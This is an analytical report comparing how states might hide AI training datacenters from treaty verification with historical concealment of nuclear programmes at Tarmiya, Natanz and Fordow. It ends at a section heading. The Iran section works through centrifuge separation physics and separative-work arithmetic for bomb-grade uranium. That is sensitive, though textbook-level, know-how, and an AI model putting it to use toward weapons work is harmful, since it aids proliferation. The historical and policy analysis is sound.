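# Hiding state AI datacenters from treaty inspectors, compared with covert nuclear sites

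## What an AI treaty would limit and how hidden sites are looked for

A treaty on AI training would limit how states train advanced artificial intelligence models, or how much computing power they use to do it. No such treaty was in force in December 2026. Under one, a government could cheat by training models in a datacenter it had never reported, which the other parties would have to find without its help. States have long faced a similar problem in searching for secret nuclear sites, with mixed results. Inspectors and intelligence services missed a large weapons programme in Iraq before 1991, and in 2003 inferred one that no longer existed. In Iran and Syria they learned of secret plants before the plants began operating.

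### Training clusters and how to count them

Training creates or improves an AI model. Chips process a very large amount of text or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference is running an existing model, for example to answer a user's question. The same chips can do both, and the operator of a large site can split it among many training and inference jobs.

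The biggest training jobs need many thousands of chips that exchange results constantly, so developers usually put the chips in one place. The research organisation Epoch AI builds a public database, *AI Data Centers*, from satellite imagery and permits. It counts a group of buildings as one datacenter if they have specialised AI hardware, share an owner or operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 km apart. A treaty would be concerned with a slightly narrower unit, the cluster, which is a building or campus whose chips are wired together so that they can work on a single task. A colocated cluster has all its chips at one site, and a dispersed one has them at several.

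AI chips differ greatly in speed, so computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than by counting chips. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's (about 2 × 10¹⁵), then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 H100e. The unit is based on specifications, and real performance can differ, but it is accurate enough to compare sites that differ by a factor of ten.

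From here on, this report uses a secret cluster of 100,000 H100e as its example and calls it the reference cluster. The table compares it with Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest known sites in late November 2026, and with a Chinese site of similar size described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing hardware alone, without cooling.

| Site | Computing power (H100e) | IT power (MW) | Multiple of the reference cluster |
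|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 14.8 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 | 10.2 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 | 8.2 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 676 | 7.7 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 636 | 7.7 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 81,000 | 170 | 0.8 |

The reference cluster is thus about a fifteenth the size of the largest site. Two years earlier it would have been the largest. By Epoch AI's count, Colossus 1 took the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100e, and the record has doubled roughly every seven months since that site opened. A state that hid such a cluster would have far less hardware than the largest openly operated sites, but if a treaty held everyone else back, the relevant comparison would be with what the treaty still allowed. A cluster of 100,000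 H100e would cost about $3 billion at the cost per unit that Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* implies for Abilene, and nearly $8 billion at Horinger's cost per unit.

What a treaty would actually restrict is less settled. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China under which each side must declare in advance, and allow monitoring of, any training run above a set quantity of computation. That is a warning system and leaves both sides free to go on developing. A stricter treaty would cap the computation, and some draft agreements set their limits by the number of chips in one place. These quantities are linked by simple arithmetic:

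computation = number of chips × rated speed × share of rated speed achieved × time

If the reference cluster runs for 100 days at 40% of its rated speed, it performs 100,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), or about 7 × 10²⁶ operations. A cluster a tenth of the size would need 1,000 days for the same total, so a state that wants to cheat quickly needs a very large number of chips. Inspectors cannot see from outside how much computation a site performs, but that many chips take up space and draw power, which can be detected.

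### The two routes to bomb material

A nuclear programme also has a physical bottleneck, the explosive material. One way to get it is to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors use fuel with 3% to 5%, and weapons designers want around 90%. Enrichment plants today usually use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the heavier molecules of a uranium gas concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in chains called cascades. Such a plant can be compact. The same machines can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, so finding a plant does not by itself show what it is for.

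The other route uses a reactor, where uranium-238, the common isotope, absorbs a neutron and turns after two radioactive decays into plutonium-239, which also works in a bomb. The state must then take out the fuel, dissolve it and chemically separate the plutonium behind heavy shielding in a reprocessing plant. A reactor gives off heat for as long as it runs, so it needs a river, cooling towers or some other way to get rid of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats about 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the amount at which it can no longer rule out the making of a bomb.

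An AI datacenter resembles both a reactor and a centrifuge plant. It turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, as a reactor does with the energy of its fuel, and like a centrifuge plant it can do permitted and forbidden work on the same equipment. The comparison is weakest for the output, because a trained model is a file rather than a metal like plutonium that somebody has to store and guard. Klyman and Piliero wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that a state can't easily move reactors, fuel or centrifuges unnoticed, whereas AI models spread freely once a developer has released them. A search that finds a datacenter only after the training run has finished may therefore be too late.

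### Declared and undeclared sites

Verifying compliance with a treaty involves two different jobs. The first is checking declared sites, which are those the state has reported to the treaty body. Inspectors know where these sites are and check that the activity there matches the state's reports. Under its safeguards, the IAEA compares operators' accounts of nuclear material with its own measurements, and uses monitoring and inspections to confirm that none of the material has gone into weapons. In Daley's hypothetical treaty, AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records of chip use, and a joint secretariat would compare these with inventories of chips.

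An undeclared site produces no such records to compare. Daley calls computing "moderately transparent" because datacenters and their power supplies are visible infrastructure, and an agreement could require logs from them once they are identified. Most of the difficulty is in identifying them. A state could keep perfect records at every declared site and do its forbidden training elsewhere, so compliance at known sites is weak evidence about unknown ones. Inspections of declared sites do help in one way, because chips counted there cannot be running in secret elsewhere.

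Proposals for AI often borrow from nuclear verification without specifying which part. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) separates two traditions. IAEA safeguards work within a state. They are meant to show that a civilian nuclear programme is civilian, and to detect in good time any diversion of a significant quantity of material. In arms control, states agree with each other on limits and on a protocol for judging whether each side's behaviour is consistent with them. Arms control methods vary. Verification of the INF Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow gave up a class of missiles, was extremely intrusive, while the monitoring system of the nuclear test ban treaty works entirely at a distance.

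A treaty on AI training would probably need elements of both arms control and safeguards. States would make the agreement with each other, as in arms control, but the daily work of accounting for chips inside companies would look more like safeguards. A secret datacenter is mainly an arms control problem, because domestic regulators are no help when their own government is cheating, though they may well catch a private firm that breaks the rules.

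Engineers cannot settle how much certainty the parties should demand. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during negotiations over a comprehensive nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections could also be used for espionage. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Panda and McKeon similarly write that available technology has limited nuclear verification over its longer history, but that the main obstacles have been political.

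### How a hidden site comes to light

Investigators have three broad sources: remote sensing, records of what a state has bought, and people who know about the project. Remote sensing means observation from a distance, mainly by satellite. Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for a state's use of its own satellites, intercepted communications and other remote collection to check on a treaty partner.

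Commercial satellite imagery can already reveal a lot about sites that nobody is hiding. At Horinger, Epoch AI dated the clearing of the land to October 2023 and the start of operation in the first building to June 2025. It based the second date partly on the coloured smears that spinning cooling fans leave in satellite pictures, and for a later building it also used parked cars as a clue. But Epoch also relied on company disclosures and a local government notice, and a state hiding a datacenter would publish neither. The chips inside are also much harder to judge than the power supply. On 6 November 2026 Epoch revised its entry for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, because it had changed its view of which chips Huawei had installed. The changelog shows estimated computing power falling from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while estimated power fell only from 199 to 197 MW.

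Sites drawing less than 100 MW are also harder to find, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The reference cluster would be close to that threshold, drawing roughly 85 MW of IT power with hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's and about 210 MW with hardware as efficient as Horinger's. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* overview estimates that its database covered 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. Epoch deliberately limits the database's scope and relies on public and commercial sources, so this figure is a poor guide to what an intelligence service could find. It does show how much computing a careful public inventory can leave out even when no one is trying to hide it.

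The time to search is also fairly short. Epoch reports that large AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The training itself may take only months. The balance between hiding and finding also changes over time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes a technological race between ways to conceal nuclear programmes and ways to expose them.

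Investigators can use procurement records to look for a hidden datacenter without seeing the building. Five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power, so most chips start from a small number of sellers. Public sales figures are too rough to show whether chips are missing. Epoch AI's estimates mostly have 90% intervals that span a factor of about two, and a gap of 100,000 chips would fall within them. A treaty body would need a chain of custody, a continuous record of where each chip is and who holds it.

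People are the least predictable source of evidence. A secret site needs builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom may defect, talk carelessly or pass documents to a foreign intelligence service. They can reveal what a building is for, which images seldom do, but they also make mistakes and sometimes lie.

### Who wants a treaty, and the dispute over the nuclear comparison

Several prominent figures have called for international control of AI, though not always for limits on training. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have argued for an international body modelled on the IAEA, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Shaw, Herzog and Potter warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Opponents include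 Dodge and Hochberg, who argue in a 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the rule of law holds American companies to the terms.

Their objection depends partly on whether the cheating would be caught. If a secret cluster would very likely be discovered in time, bad faith would be more a reason for strict verification than for having no treaty. Otherwise, they would have a strong case.

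Other critics argue that nuclear weapons are the wrong model altogether. The comparison is common, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on it. Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche make the main objection in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, where they write that the nuclear world "holds no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). AI companies release models to the public as part of their business. Gibbons adds that the harm from AI comes after release, when people misuse the models at scale. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast discussion, LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks.

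Daley also doubts that a state leading in AI would have much reason to accept any monitoring if its lead could bring a lasting monopoly. Some nuclear agreements, by contrast, rested partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability.

None of these critics rejects the nuclear record entirely. Panda and McKeon name verification as one area where the troubled analogy offers useful guidance. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", meaning that arms control offers ways to think about what outsiders can observe, what access reveals and how much doubt is tolerable, without implying that states will want the same bargains. That limit on the comparison seems right. The objection about public release applies once a model exists, whereas keeping a datacenter secret means hiding buildings, equipment and staff before then. The nuclear cases are evidence about hiding those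 things, although the facilities did different work and most of the cases date from years when commercial satellite imagery was scarcer than now.

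## Iraq: a weapons programme missed before 1991 and wrongly inferred in 2003

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and it let the IAEA inspect its research reactors. During the 1980s it also built a secret enrichment programme. Foreign governments failed to notice the programme's main method and scale until inspectors exposed them in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to open its sites. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, having wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Both errors are unusually well documented because of those inspections and because an American-led team searched the country after the invasion.

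### An enrichment method nobody was looking for

*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) describes the concealment from the perspective of two inspectors who served on the teams that uncovered it. Iraqi officials told them that the country turned from reactors to enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. From 1982, Iraqi engineers explored several enrichment methods, putting the most effort into electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses machines called calutrons.

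A calutron separates uranium isotopes by bending a beam of charged uranium atoms in a strong magnetic field. The radius of the curve grows with the square root of an atom's mass, so uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter path than uranium-238. At a radius of 1.2 m, the size of Iraq's main production machines, the two isotopes are about 15 mm apart after half a turn, and separate pockets catch them. Each machine handles very little material, so a plant needs dozens of them and a great deal of electricity. The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then switched to cheaper methods and declassified much of the calutron data.

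The old method suited Iraq because the country had cheap electricity, including hydroelectric capacity that was often idle, and any research laboratory could buy the vacuum parts, machine tools and electronics without meeting export controls. The IAEA's consolidated report on Iraq, which forms most of the United Nations' *Note du Secrétaire général* (1997), adds that Iraq at first left centrifuges and lasers out of its strategy because they were more complex and required controlled equipment. Iraqi officials also told inspectors that they had dropped gaseous diffusion partly because they thought the purchases would attract attention. If they were telling the truth, the need for secrecy helped determine which technology Iraq chose.

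Davis and Kay call the failure to consider calutrons a major intelligence error, which national agencies shared with the IAEA and independent experts. Those experts had underestimated how much modern equipment could improve a 1940s design. Iraq's engineers added microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-assisted controls, and aimed to keep the machines running more than half the time. Some specialists still found it hard to believe that Iraq had chosen calutrons after inspectors had begun to uncover them. However, Gsponer (2001) writes in *Iraq's calutrons* that he had concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use them. He did not write up his discovery until 1995 or later, so his account is not evidence that governments ignored a warning.

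Anyone searching for secret AI training could make a similar mistake by assuming one make of chip or one standard layout. That assumption would probably be harder to maintain, though, because AI hardware is in commercial use and analysts follow its development closely, whereas calutrons had been out of favour for decades.

### Tuwaitha and Tarmiya

Iraq's declared nuclear research centre was at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The IAEA inspected two small reactors there, while Iraqi engineers ran prototype calutrons in other buildings on the site from 1985. Safeguards then applied to declared nuclear material and gave inspectors no routine access to the rest of a site. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but had never done so in any country. Davis and Kay found no record of a government requesting one in Iraq or offering information to justify it. The agency's directors also had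 a policy of not working with intelligence services. IAEA member states changed several of these rules after 1991.

The production plant was at Tarmiya, on the Tigris 45 km north of Baghdad. A Yugoslav firm built it to Iraqi specifications. The main hall measured about 80 by 120 m and was designed to hold 70 large calutrons. The site lacked the air defences and rows of security fences that analysts might have expected around a nuclear plant, but inspectors later discovered that the whole surrounding district was a closed military zone. Underground cables brought electricity from a major substation several kilometres away and distributed it around the site, so there was no line of pylons to reveal the plant's unusually high electricity use. The chemistry buildings had heavy air filtration that could stop particles from escaping.

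Tarmiya's power supply was within the range that the reference cluster would need. Its own substation could deliver 175 MW, and two buildings beside the main hall held 132 transformers of 1 MW each. Iraq therefore built a site with that much power without outsiders working out its purpose. Tarmiya is a somewhat weaker precedent for hiding a datacenter than this suggests, because it never operated at full power. Only eight of the 70 calutrons were working, intermittently, when the war began, whereas a datacenter would draw most of its power day and night during a training run.

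Satellites had recorded a large industrial site at Tarmiya, but analysts failed to recognise its purpose because they had little reason to connect it with enrichment until the Iraqis reacted to an air strike. During the war, analysts listed Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory, and an American aircraft diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment, which convinced the Americans that the site mattered. Heavy raids followed on Tarmiya and on Ash Sharqat, far to the north, where Iraq had put up identical buildings from the same plans.

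Analysts had seen the larger site and misread it, but they could not locate the smaller centrifuge programme. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, a chapter of the 2004 report by the team that searched Iraq after the invasion, outsiders knew before 1991 that the programme existed. Yet they did not find its research centre at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, or the production site under construction at Al Furat, and wartime bombers attacked neither. Davis and Kay note that even 1,000 centrifuges are fairly easy to hide because the machines are small.

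Because of these gaps, American intelligence seriously underestimated Iraq's programme. In November 1990 it judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts had detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme. This judgement is described in the *Case Study* of the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush set up to examine the later intelligence failure and which reported in 2005. Davis and Kay thought that Tarmiya could have put Iraq within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for a bomb. That figure assumes the plant would have reached its design output, which was far from certain. According to the IAEA's 1997 report to the United Nations, Tarmiya produced 685 g of uranium with an average enrichment of 3%, about a fifth of what the working machines should have achieved.

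### How the programme came out

The ceasefire terms in Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its nuclear facilities within 15 days and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. On 18 April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no nuclear weapons and nothing else that the resolution covered. Nine days later it listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim, but left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, the centrifuge sites and Al Atheer, where it planned to develop and build the weapon. The IAEA later wrote that the press had speculated for years about secret work, but that its inspectors had no hard information. Governments now passed information to the inspectors, who used it to set out to look for centrifuges.

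The first team arrived in May. At Tarmiya it ruled out both centrifuges and missiles, and the power supply and layout of the main hall fitted a calutron plant. While the team was in Iraq, a defector left the country and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. The buildings at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were already known, but by naming the process he made it much easier to understand what they were for. Inspectors could test his claim against the transformers and the floor plan, which made it much more useful than an unsupported story.

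Iraq was meanwhile trying to remove the evidence. In May and early June, observers saw crews repeatedly bury, dig up and move large round objects near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. On 23 June inspectors photographed crated equipment through the fence of a military site at Abu Ghraib, but guards refused them entry. When they got in three days later, the site was empty. On 28 June they arrived without warning at a military transport compound near Falluja. The guards again kept them out but let some of them climb a water tower, and they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove 30 km around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi security men fired shots.

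The photographs showed parts of calutron magnets. They gave the Security Council physical evidence that Iraq had an undeclared programme and was obstructing the inspections. On 7 July, Iraq admitted to large enrichment programmes. One complete magnet was about 5.5 m across and weighed more than 50 tons, so it was very hard to move without being noticed. AI servers would be far easier to load onto trucks, but the state would still have to explain an empty hall with a 100 MW power supply and cooling plant.

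Iraq now admitted enriching uranium but denied intending to make a weapon. Documents seized in September disproved the denial. On 23 September, in an office building in Baghdad, a team under Kay found design calculations for an implosion bomb, in which explosives compress the nuclear material. Iraqi officials took most of the papers back for about six hours and, as they later admitted, removed those on weapon design, but the inspectors had kept enough to show what Al Atheer was for. The next day the team found procurement and personnel records in another building, and security forces held the inspectors in the car park for four days. Intelligence services had known about that building for some time, and it was across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. According to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports by the Federation of American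 Scientists, Iraq conceded on 21 October that it had also built Al Atheer for weapons work.

The captured archive contained nothing on centrifuges. Iraq claimed that its centrifuge work had been limited to research at Tuwaitha, and it largely kept to that story until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run the nuclear programme, left the country. In May 1991 Kamel had ordered his staff to collect and hide the incriminating papers and equipment. The government, presumably expecting him to talk, then handed over a large store of documents that it said it had found at his family's farm. It confirmed that Rashdiya had been the centrifuge headquarters and admitted that its bomb design was much further advanced than it had said. It also disclosed a plan from August 1990 to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards and use it to build a weapon quickly.

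Kamel's defection therefore revealed much about how far Iraq had got but little that still needed destroying. Inspectors had finished most of the demolition by the end of 1992 and found only a few more items after 1995. They had also accounted for all the reactor fuel that Iraq had planned to divert. Safeguards had worked for the material that Iraq declared, but they had not detected Tarmiya.

### How suspicion became a false finding

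The discoveries of 1991 changed how American analysts read later evidence. They had missed a large programme, and the WMD Commission reports that by 2002 they feared a similar surprise. Iraq also could not prove that it had stopped, because it had destroyed equipment in 1991 without inspectors present and had poor records of what it had done. Inspectors eventually saw only about 70% of the items on a 62-page list of equipment that the nuclear programme had given the Special Guard to hide or destroy. Iraq's accounts were also short by just under 3,000 kg of natural uranium, or 1.5% of what it had processed, though ordinary production losses and bomb damage could explain the gap.

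In its 1997 report to the United Nations, the IAEA said it had found no sign that Iraq retained any capacity to produce weapons material in useful amounts. It added that no countrywide search can prove the absence of things that are easy to hide, and that how much uncertainty to accept was a political judgement. A register of AI chips would probably leave similar gaps. Chips fail, and owners scrap or resell them, so an honest government might be unable to account for several thousand, and its treaty partners would have to decide whether the shortfall indicated cheating.

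In 1997 American agencies agreed that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb once it restarted its nuclear programme, but they could not tell whether it had already restarted. Inspections ended in 1998, and as late as December 2000 the agencies had seen no major step towards a new programme.

The judgement began to shift in March 2001, with intelligence reports that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes. The CIA concluded that they were most likely rotors for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use and more likely to be bodies for 81 mm artillery rockets. Iraq had declared such rockets to inspectors in 1996, with tubes of the same alloy and dimensions. But the US Army's centre for conventional weapons judged the tubes a poor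 choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges.

Everyone agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge with some modification, but this was weak evidence of enrichment unless an Iraq with a secret programme was much more likely to order them than an Iraq that only wanted rockets. The analysts mostly failed to make that comparison. They also dismissed Iraq's own explanation as a cover story and attributed the shortage of other evidence partly to skilful concealment. Analysts who expect a hidden programme to leave no visible evidence can't count the absence of evidence against it. The commission wrote that they had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

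In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged with "moderate confidence", in a joint National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a weapon within the decade. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from that conclusion. The Department of Energy rejected the aluminium tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion on other grounds, such as purchases of magnets and balancing machines, which also had civilian or conventional military uses. Most agencies gave little weight to a claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Niger, which rested partly on documents that turned out to be forged.

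Unreliable defectors did more damage outside the nuclear field. Almost everything the agencies believed about mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. Inspectors could walk through the plant that the engineer described in 1991, but Curveball's handlers never properly checked who he was or what he could have known. CIA analysts believed him mainly because his account fitted what they already thought. The estimate also included material from a second source, whom officials had already identified as a fabricator.

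Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, and the IAEA concluded before the invasion that the tubes were probably for rockets. Access to the country had corrected the error, but the CIA was not persuaded. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgements and blamed thin intelligence and poor analysis. It accepted that Iraq's record had made suspicion reasonable, but criticised the agencies for turning a hypothesis into a presumption and not telling policymakers how little evidence they had.

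### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it declined steadily afterwards. Several senior officials assumed he would try again once the United Nations lifted its sanctions, but the investigators found no concerted effort to restart the programme.

The investigators also traced the tubes' demanding specifications, which had impressed the CIA, to a committee that Iraq formed in 2000 to make its rockets more accurate. To make the rockets more uniform, the committee cut the permitted variation in tube mass from ±150 g to ±30 g. Iraq wanted a protective coating and careful packing because earlier tubes had corroded in outdoor storage. Some evidence fits this account less well. In the last months before the war, Iraq accepted lower-quality home-made tubes, which suggests that it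 had never needed such precise ones. The investigators attributed the excessive precision largely to bureaucracy and to engineers' fear of their superiors. That is plausible, though it relies partly on interviews with officials whose accounts conflicted.

The search did find banned documents and components that the former head of the centrifuge programme had hidden through all the years of inspection. A scientist from the calutron programme had also kept some. In 1997 the IAEA had said it could not rule out that centrifuge parts and copies of weapons documents remained in Iraq. An inspector who found such a cache in 2002 would have had proof of a violation, and could easily have mistaken it for proof of a working programme.

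## Iran: the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow

Iran built two uranium enrichment plants without telling the IAEA, and both became public before they had enriched any uranium. An exile group revealed the plant at Natanz in August 2002. In September 2009, three Western leaders revealed the second, inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Iran then kept both plants, opened them to inspectors and expanded its programme, which it has always called peaceful. Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025, and inspectors have not returned.

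### Why a centrifuge plant is small and quiet

Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, is a tube about 1.8 m long and 10 cm wide that spins in a vacuum with its wall moving at roughly 350 m per second. It contains uranium hexafluoride, a uranium compound that turns to gas when warmed. Spinning raises the ratio of heavy to light molecules at the wall, compared with the axis, by a factor of

exp(ΔM v² / 2RT)

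where ΔM is the difference in molar mass between the two kinds of molecule (3 g), v the speed of the wall, R the gas constant and T the temperature. For an IR-1 at room temperature the factor is about 1.08. A slow circulation up and down the tube multiplies this small effect, and pipes carry the slightly enriched gas to the next machine in the cascade.

The older industrial method, gaseous diffusion, pumps uranium gas repeatedly through porous barriers. It uses around 50 times as much electricity as centrifuges for the same result and needs enormous halls and a lot of cooling. Calutrons also need heavy power supplies, as Tarmiya's substation showed. A centrifuge plant with a few thousand machines fits in a medium-sized hall and runs on an ordinary industrial supply. Its pipes operate below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mostly draws air in and lets very little uranium out.

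### Natanz and the exiles' source

Engineers at Natanz, in central Iran, built two large halls in pits, roofed them with concrete and covered them with earth. Figures in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) imply that the first hall had room for about 23,600 centrifuges, in eight units, each with 18 cascades of 164 machines.

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the political arm of an exiled opposition movement, named Natanz at a press conference in Washington. It described the site as a plant for making nuclear fuel and did not mention centrifuges. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, published satellite pictures of Natanz and argued that the halls there were for enrichment. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had already raised Natanz with the head of Iran's atomic energy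 organisation in September, and he visited in February 2003, according to Daily Alert's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a summary of the agency's June 2003 report. Iran then acknowledged its centrifuge programme.

The exiles said that their own network inside Iran had found the site. Journalists and analysts have since suggested that Israeli intelligence gave them the information, or that American agencies already knew about Natanz. No public document settles the matter. The group was vague about the plant's purpose, which could mean that its source had only partial knowledge, as a builder might, or that an intelligence service had removed details from the tip to protect its methods. The group later made many other claims about secret sites, several of which did not hold up. This one was valuable because it named a place that other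 people could photograph and the IAEA could ask to visit.

Smaller activities had stayed hidden for much longer. Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and tested centrifuges in a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric. It admitted in October 2003 that it had used uranium in those tests, after inspectors' samples cast doubt on its earlier denials. The foreign secretary's preface to *Iran Nuclear*, a UK Foreign Office collection of documents, refers to fuel-cycle work over as much as 18 years, much of it long undeclared. A workshop in a city was evidently far easier to hide than a plant built for thousands of centrifuges.

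### Fordow becomes public

Iran told the IAEA in a letter dated 21 September 2009 that it was building a second, "pilot" enrichment plant. Four days later Barack Obama, Gordon Brown and Nicolas Sarkozy announced at a summit in Pittsburgh that Iran had been building it in secret. American officials said that Western intelligence agencies had tracked the site for several years, and that Iran wrote the letter because it had found out they knew about the plant.

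Inspectors toured the Fordow plant on 26 and 27 October. They found mounting pads and pipework for about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades, but no centrifuges yet. Iran expected to start the plant in 2011. Several governments had given the IAEA extensive information on the design, and it matched what the inspectors saw. Satellites cannot photograph pipework inside a mountain, so some of this information must have come from people, documents or intercepted communications.

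The parties disagreed about when the Fordow project began. Iran said it had prepared several protected sites for wartime use and assigned Fordow to its atomic energy organisation in the second half of 2007. The governments that had supplied the design information said design work started in 2006. Commercial satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. The images are consistent with either account, because a tunnel for centrifuges looks much the same as a tunnel for a command post.

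Western governments seem to have known about Fordow for some time before they told the public. They had reason to be careful after the mistake over Iraq's aluminium tubes, and they had sources to protect. The delay did no great harm because Iran had not finished the plant. A similar delay would matter more for AI, because a covert training run might be finished before anyone disclosed it.

### What 3,000 centrifuges could produce

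Obama said that the plant's size and configuration did not fit a peaceful programme. The argument rests on arithmetic that anyone can check. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU), calculated as

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the masses in kilograms of the enriched product, the waste and the uranium feed, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. The IAEA's production figures for Natanz in the year to October 2009 imply that each IR-1 centrifuge delivered about half a separative work unit a year, assuming the product was 3.5% uranium-235. At that rate, 3,000 machines would deliver about 1,500 units a year.

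| Task | Effort (SWU) | Time for 3,000 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fuel for a large power reactor | about 120,000 | 80 years |
| Material for one bomb, from natural uranium | 5,400 | 3.6 years |
| The same, from 3.5% reactor fuel | 1,500 | 1 year |
| The same, from 60% enriched uranium | 60 | 2 weeks |

The three bomb rows are for 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment, assuming the waste still contains 0.3%, 0.7% and 20% uranium-235 respectively. The times don't include setting up the cascades.

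Fordow was far too small to fuel a power reactor. American officials estimated that it could produce about one bomb's worth of material a year, which matches the calculation for a plant that starts with reactor fuel. Most of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapons grade goes into reaching the first few per cent, so a plant's output depends heavily on its starting material.

These figures are weaker evidence of intent than they first appear. Natanz was running only 3,936 centrifuges in early November 2009, so Fordow would have been about three-quarters as large as the plant it was supposed to back up. Iran said it wanted a "contingency enrichment plant" so that an attack on Natanz would not stop enrichment, and a plant of that size could have served that purpose. The bomb calculation also depends on the source of the uranium. Natanz's low-enriched uranium was under IAEA seals and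 cameras, so Iran could hardly have moved it to a secret plant unnoticed. With natural uranium, which would also have had to come from an unmonitored source, one bomb would have taken more than three years.

Critics still doubted the official explanation. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* called the IAEA credulous for using Iran's name for the site, the Fordow *Fuel* Enrichment Plant.

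Much stronger evidence emerged in January 2018, when Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took about half a tonne of documents and discs on Iran's past nuclear work. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu displayed them in April. The Institute for Science and International Security studied some of the papers and concluded that Iran had first planned Fordow in the early 2000s to produce weapons-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year, which would explain the construction visible from 2002 to 2004. Iran called the archive a fabrication, and Israel chose which documents outsiders could examine. But inspectors following leads from the archive and elsewhere found traces of uranium at several places Iran had never declared, so at least part of the archive seems to have been genuine. Iran had kept the records for some 15 years after the IAEA and Western governments say it ended its organised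 weapons programme.

### When Iran had to report the plant

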